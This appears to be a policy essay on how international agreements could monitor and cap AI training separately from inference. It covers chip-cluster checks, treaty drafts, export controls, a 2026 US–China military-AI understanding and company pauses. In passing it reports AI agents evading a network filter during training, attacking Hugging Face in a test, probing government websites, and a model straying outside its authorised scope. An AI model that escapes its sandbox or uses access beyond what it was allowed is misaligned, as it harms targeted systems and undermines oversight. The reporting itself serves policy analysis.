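Traffic leaving the building is weaker evidence. A cluster that serves the public sends out a steady stream of answers, while a pre-training run may send out almost nothing until it ends. But a company that uses a model only for its own research may also send out little, so low outgoing traffic does not prove that a cluster is training.

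### Proposed checks

One of the simplest proposals is to limit the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The group could still exchange text with users, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run.

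If the cluster in the example consists of Nvidia H100 chips running at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, it has about 1,100 of them, and a group of 128 can write about 660,000 tokens, or 2.6 million bytes of text, a second. Sending a single set of corrections through a connection of that capacity would take 21 hours instead of two seconds. Users also send text in, so a practical connection would have to be faster, but even at ten times the capacity each exchange would take two hours.

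Such a limit separates inference from large training runs but not from small ones, because it does not prevent training inside one group. A group of 128 chips could do the fine-tuning in the earlier distillation example in less than a day. It would need about 26 months to train the example model, but if the computation required fell threefold each year, two years later it could train an equally good model in about three months. The parties would therefore have to keep shrinking the groups. They would also have to tighten the limits on connections between groups as newer training methods needed less communication.

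Other checks focus on the work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six sources of evidence that could back each other up: features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table combines this paper's assessment with that of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and adds what each check would probably expose.

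| Check | How mature it is | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment | The number and layout of the chips |
| Power measurements | Unreliable alone against a state that wants to cheat | When the cluster is busy |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, unless that centre keeps them sealed |
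| Secure devices attached to chips | One version might take under two years to design and test, by an estimate from late 2024 | Possibly everything, unless the device reports only whether the rules were kept |
| Features built into chips | Serious unsolved security problems; owners may have to replace chips | Potentially the most detail of any check |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available soon, but of unknown reliability | Whatever the staff know and disclose |

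Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. Their paper had not gone through peer review.

Repeating declared work to check it has no real counterpart in weapons inspections, because inspectors cannot rerun a missile test. Suppose a data centre declares thousands of jobs of similar size and 3 per cent of the declarations are false. If inspectors repeat 100 jobs chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one with a false declaration. They still need to recognise it, and a different output does not prove that a declaration was false, because tiny rounding differences can make the same model choose a different word.

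The owner would then have to show that the verified work accounts for nearly all the available chip time. This resembles nuclear safeguards, in which some material always remains unaccounted for. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the example training run takes 2.4 million. If inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of the time, the missing hours would be enough for a full run in less than seven months. To keep the missing hours below one run a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the time.

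*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include inspectors on site and five include limits on connections, but only three include repeating declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can control a known site even if the permitted amount of computation falls, because they can cut the power as a last resort. Cutting the power would enforce a ban on training, but it would also stop all inference, so it can't apply different rules to the two.

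They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The example cluster has about 1,000 chips, or perhaps a few thousand if they ran less efficiently. The research group Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and a government could find more. But an agreement that relied on satellite images alone would leave many chips unexamined.

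### Reinforcement learning on both sides of the line

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference because most of the chips may be running the model to generate attempts, as about four-fifths were for Beam. The rest update the weights and keep sending new versions to the chips generating attempts. An inspector who classified each chip separately would see a medium-sized training run next to a much larger inference service, although the whole cluster was working on one training run.

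If new weights arrive regularly at chips that supposedly only serve users, inspectors could infer that the chips are being used for reinforcement learning. Ordinary service can continue for weeks with the same weights, while reinforcement learning replaces them repeatedly. Inspectors could detect the replacements by fingerprinting the weights or by looking for large transfers into the chips. Companies also update the models they serve, so the parties would need a rule about how often they may do so without notice.

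The attempts themselves are harder to classify, because they are text and inspectors cannot tell from traffic measurements whether that text will go to a customer, to a researcher or into a training run. Inspectors could repeat parts of the declared training to check the developer's records of its training data, but they would need access to the data and methods that companies most want to protect.

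A rule for chips would therefore work best if it distinguished updating weights from running them, without trying to determine the purpose of each computation. It would leave generating training text to other rules. It would also miss improvements that come from letting a finished model think for longer, which Daley gives as a reason why training computation cannot remain the measure forever.

### How certain is certain enough?

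Even good measurements leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

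Daley expects the same argument over AI, complicated by better software, which may detect more violations but can also draw more conclusions from harmless-looking data. For example, a series of reports on chip use might show how often a company runs experiments. If the inspected country then restricts the data, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access. Daley proposes letting inspected parties check exactly what a monitoring system collects, keeps and passes on, but calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

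Coe and Vaynman suggest leaving inspections to a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. Inspectors in Iraq worked for a third party, the United Nations, and their case shows why governments might not trust one. Technology also only partly explains any agreement. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from changes in domestic politics can make arms control possible between enemies.

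### Is AI the kind of thing that states can count?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think better inspections would not help because arms control is the wrong tool for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy on 13 July, they call the approach a "category error". They argue that treaties count and cap weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and states compete over the chips, factories, engineers and electricity behind it. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They would prefer the United States to deny China chips and the machines that make them.

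Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing the category argument, based on one author's conversation with it. That does not make the argument wrong, but its example of a legal brief and a fraudulent email covers only inference. It is a good argument against rules on what a model may do, because the two tasks are physically the same. Training is physically different, because thousands of chips exchange data for weeks and the model's weights change.

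Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on counting chips. They call hardware the most visible input and want strict controls even on chips that have already been sold, which a government cannot enforce without knowing where the chips are and who uses them. They could reply that export controls are useful even if they leak, while a treaty that binds only the honest side may be worse than no treaty. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how well each side can detect cheating, not on how many uses AI has. They also cite evidence of leaks, including a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken a treaty as well as export controls.

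Vaynman and Volpe offer the critics some support. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, and means of production. They expect that most of these would count as widely used and hard to distinguish, and they know of no international agreement that limits them. But they attribute the lack of agreements partly to the small benefit of restraint in such cases. Governments that feared advanced AI might see a much larger benefit.

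Hatz's review of 43 works on AI and nuclear history also responds to the charge that comparing the two is a category error. Critics point to many differences, including AI's basis in software, its speed of development, the leading role of private companies and the absence of any shared shock like Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that most uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that an inspection method works for uranium but fails for software. This is a convincing defence of studying the precedents, but it does not show that a cap on AI would work.

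In 2023, Baker, who also led the RAND paper, compared the likely obstacles to verifying limits on large-scale training, such as secrecy, cost and lack of precedent, with those that nuclear inspectors had faced. He concluded that each could become no worse than a difficulty that some nuclear agreement had already overcome. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and governments would have to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Nuclear safeguards grew in this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

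Baker's conclusion is therefore conditional, and the RAND paper confirms that the engineering was far from complete two years later.

Supporters of separate rules for training and inference would have to show that the checks work on real clusters. They would need to measure how large a training run must be for inspectors to detect it, how soon inspectors can detect it, how often they raise false alarms, and what else they learn. If a run takes 90 days, detecting it after four months would be too late. They would also have to show that the number of chips outside the system is too small to matter.

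AI's many uses are not enough to show that inspection would fail. The chemical industry supplies much of the economy and has admitted inspectors since 1997. The comparison is imperfect, because armed forces may come to depend on AI far more than they depend on toxic chemicals. Critics would have a stronger case if they showed that a state could hide a large training run from the best available checks, or that any check good enough to find one would reveal more than governments could tolerate.

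Both sides could test such claims before anyone negotiates a limit. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for a project that long and recommends short rounds of joint tests, which companies and independent scientists could begin unofficially.

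## Which stage do current AI rules and draft treaties limit?

No treaty in force caps AI training or inference, but governments and companies restrict AI in looser ways. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would be much stricter.

| Measure | What it limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China understanding of November 2026 | Use by armed forces | Each government, for itself |
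| EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing directly, but training above it triggers duties | The European Commission |
| US export controls | Supply of chips, and so both training and inference | The US Commerce Department |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Training, and at OpenAI some inference | The company itself |
| Withheld releases and restricted access | Service to customers | The company itself |

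### Humans in military decisions

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed on a limit to the military use of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of the limit: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

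The first of these rules covers every military decision, even the choice of a supply route. The second covers only major actions. The third applies only to the launch of an operation, so a model could direct the operation once a person had started it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute could arguably also satisfy a requirement for human involvement.

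Beijing has described the conversation in more general terms. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds a call for more communication and coordination. Xi does not mention military decisions in either report. China may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have read a specific promise into a general phrase. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

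The understanding goes beyond the two countries' earlier position on nuclear weapons, but it still limits only use, and it is weaker than the Geneva Protocol, which at least had an agreed text. The two countries give up little by following it while commanders want to make the important decisions themselves. If machines came to decide so much faster that waiting for a person lost battles, the understanding would start to resemble the rules on submarines.

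The two governments have a place to work out the details, since they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent wanted their new dialogue on AI to also cover methods of testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). A limit on training seems much further away. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

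### A threshold that is not a cap

The EU AI Act is the best-known law that uses training computation as a test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers, but it may still train larger models. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare production of Schedule 3 chemicals above a threshold, so that inspectors know where to look, but doesn't limit how much can be produced.

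The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The threshold is therefore a first filter, which is appropriate because computation is a rough measure of risk.

The Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic data towards the training total, along with that used for pre-training and fine-tuning. Otherwise, a developer could leave out the computation its own model used to write training text, a problem that a treaty would also face.

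Although the test concerns training, the duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market. The Act does not apply to research and development before that point, or to systems used only for military purposes. It also limits some uses directly, for example by banning social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment).

### Chips for a rival

American export controls apply earlier than any of these rules because they restrict chips. The same chips train and run models, so the controls limit both training and inference. As of November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, which Bessent called the company's second tier.

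On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the interim rule increases scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Without the restriction on remote access, a company that could not buy chips could rent them in a data centre abroad and train the same model.

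Through export controls, the United States is limiting a rival and not itself, so they are not arms control in the sense of the earlier treaties. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. China can also restrict exports. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which high-technology industries need, and its rare earth exports to the United States are still about 75 per cent below their level before it restricted them.

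The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so. If they catch up, the United States will lose a way to limit Chinese training without having gained any right to inspect it.

### What the laboratories stopped

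In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Some of the companies' measures stopped model creation, while others only kept finished models from customers, though news reports often described them all as a slowdown.

OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, described a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) and a halt to external tests of its models' hacking skills.

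The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Most coverage called it a pause in training, but the wording also covers running the models with tools, such as a web browser. It is one of the few limits on inference that a leading developer has announced for itself.

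Withholding a release happens after a model has been trained, and it does not by itself stop the developer from running the model internally. For example, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Restricting access is a milder measure still. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but, according to Axios, planned to give only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, which works as a use limit for ordinary customers.

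All these steps are reversible, and outsiders had few ways to check them. A company under commercial pressure also decides for itself when the danger has passed. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The naval powers wanted an escalator clause for much the same reason, since they feared falling behind their rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

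### A treaty assembled from precedents

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is mainly a creation limit. MIRI is a research group that expects artificial superintelligence, if built with anything like today's methods, to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and those runs would be monitored.

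Governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. A monitored run could start only after the inspectors' organisation had received all the training code and supervised access to all the data, and the American and Chinese inspectors at the site had then both approved the run in writing. This would be unusually intrusive compared with the inspections at Votkinsk, where American inspectors could measure a truck but did not receive the drawings of the missile.

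The United States and China would each have a veto on the treaty's governing council. In an emergency, the director of its technical body could immediately lower a threshold for up to thirty days. This would be far quicker than the chemical convention's 27 months. To last longer, the change would need the council's approval, which either country could block.

People could keep using existing models. The draft lets the technical body permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, much as the chemical convention permits small amounts of nerve agent for research. Further training of a model that predates the treaty would count as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. For the example model, that is about 1 per cent of the original training computation, whereas the Washington treaty let navies add about 10 per cent to the weight of an old battleship.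 The draft sets its limits for a "training run" but does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count towards one total, and it would need to.

After almost every article, Scher and colleagues list earlier agreements and laws that did something similar.

| Part of the draft | Precedents cited |
|---|---|
| A cap on training | The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests |
| A cap below what parties already have | The Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty |
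| Registers of chips and declared sites | Washington's lists of ships, START's site diagrams, and declarations of 97 chemical weapons plants |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Inspections of missile plants under the INF Treaty |
| Export bans towards outsiders | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Western controls on Cold War trade with the Communist bloc |
| Use of chips under inspection | Nuclear safeguards, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals |
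| Limits on research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering |
| Monitoring of researchers' jobs | A centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work |

They offer no separate precedent for the cap on post-training, although the battleship allowance would have been a good one.

Scher and colleagues caution that the precedents on this list show that governments can put a measure into practice, but do not guarantee that it will work for AI. Each precedent also shows only that states accepted one measure under particular conditions. The superpowers accepted a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests after testing the larger warheads they wanted, and they accepted factory inspectors for a class of missile they were giving up. No earlier treaty combined all these measures, and states might accept each one alone but refuse them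 together.

The naval precedent also fits the draft only in part. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty because it set limits below existing levels, as their cap does. But the naval powers scrapped ships to reach those limits, while the draft lets owners keep every model above the cap. In that respect the draft is closer to the fissile material cut-off, and it shares the problem of giving a permanent lead to whoever has the most.

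Limits on research have the weakest support. Scharre and Lamberth found no ban on research as such in their survey of more than forty attempts at arms control. The Atomic Energy Act restricts what people in the United States may publish about nuclear weapons, but courts have never settled whether it can apply to ideas that private citizens develop themselves. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that wanted to print the principle of the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. At Asilomar, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments, but the guidelines were voluntary. Neither the Act nor Asilomar shows that rival states can police each other's scientists.

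Scher and colleagues think they could, because the number of people involved is small. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and believe that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them and track where they go next. This argument is weaker if AI systems do a growing share of the research. The draft lets people run existing models partly because those of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. A treaty signed now would also let people run the models of 2026, and Anthropic roughly estimates that Claude leads a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can automate much of AI development, governments must control inference as well.

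### Caps on speed

Other drafts limit how fast a cluster may compute as well as how much computation may go into a model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. The plan would start with the US government, which would ask companies that operate in the United States or use American-made chips to stop larger runs. Companies operating in the United States would also register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP with a regulator. Miotti and colleagues make a similar proposal in *A Narrow Path* (2025), while Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) limit only training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds.

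| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | 10²² | none | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Speed banned above (FLOP/s) | none | none | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Speed monitored or licensed above (FLOP/s) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | none | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |

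A cap on speed gives inspectors time, but the MIRI draft lets a monitored site have any number of chips. A site with 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, could reach the training cap in less than six hours and ten times the cap in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving so many chips in existence makes breakout fast, and they rely on on-site inspectors and the threat of enforcement to prevent it. Their draft would also let the governing council limit yearly chip production.

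Under the limits of Miotti and colleagues, the largest legal cluster would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 116 days for Aguirre's cluster. A faster cluster would be a violation, and inspectors might notice it before anyone had used it for training. The negotiators with Iran limited centrifuges as well as enrichment for the same reason.

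The speed limits allow a lot of inference. Each copy of the example model needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, so if inference were as efficient as training, a cluster at the lower limit could run a million copies and one at the higher limit ten million. Aguirre measures inference by the speed of the cluster that runs the model. Unless the parties added together all the clusters running the same model, a company could stay under the limit by dividing its customers among several. Unlike a cap on training alone, a limit for each cluster would still restrict a single very large effort, such as a model that works on one research problem with all the computation its owner can connect.

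Aguirre also counts the teacher's training towards the student's total, so that developers cannot use distillation to get around the cap. Under the MIRI cap, this rule would forbid any student of the example model, because the teacher alone used nine times the limit. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the student and teacher together would use only about 1 per cent of the limit. A strict counting rule is therefore easier to accept with the higher cap, though that cap also allows a thousand times as much training as MIRI's.

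### Development or deployment

People who want to regulate development argue that governments can still see and stop what is happening at that stage. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether anyone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. AI companies already watch for customers who try to make biological weapons, for example, but nobody knows how reliable this monitoring is or whether it would keep up with more capable models.

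Two incidents in 2026 strengthen their case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another agent reached an outside chatbot during training. A rule that took effect only when a company offered a model to customers would have come too late for both. But these incidents support rules on how developers train and test models more directly than they support a cap, because a developer could have contained its agents better without making them smaller.

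One argument for regulating deployment is that evaluators can test a finished model, while a cap on training has to use computation as a stand-in for abilities that nobody can predict. Scher and colleagues would themselves prefer a limit based on capabilities if anyone could measure them in advance. Deployment rules can also treat a medical adviser differently from a hacking tool. If a deployment rule turns out to be too strict, the company can offer the model as soon as the government relaxes it, whereas an overly strict training cap would have prevented a useful model from being made at all.

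Regulating deployment also requires less control over people who have harmed nobody. The MIRI draft would restrict research, track scientists' careers and concentrate chips in monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that a private company with an obedient superintelligence would threaten freedom more, since perhaps one to ten people would control it. Readers who doubt that anyone will soon build such a system have little reason to accept the risk of government abuse to prevent it.

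Much of the disagreement is about whether societies could recover from a serious AI failure. Governments usually regulate a new product after seeing what goes wrong. Doing the same with AI would avoid restricting many useful models, but it is a poor method if society cannot recover from the first major failure. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Scher and colleagues think that a 10 per cent risk of extinction would justify halting development for decades. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer to regulate deployment, with stricter security rules during training, but would still need a plan for what to do if a thief copies the weights.
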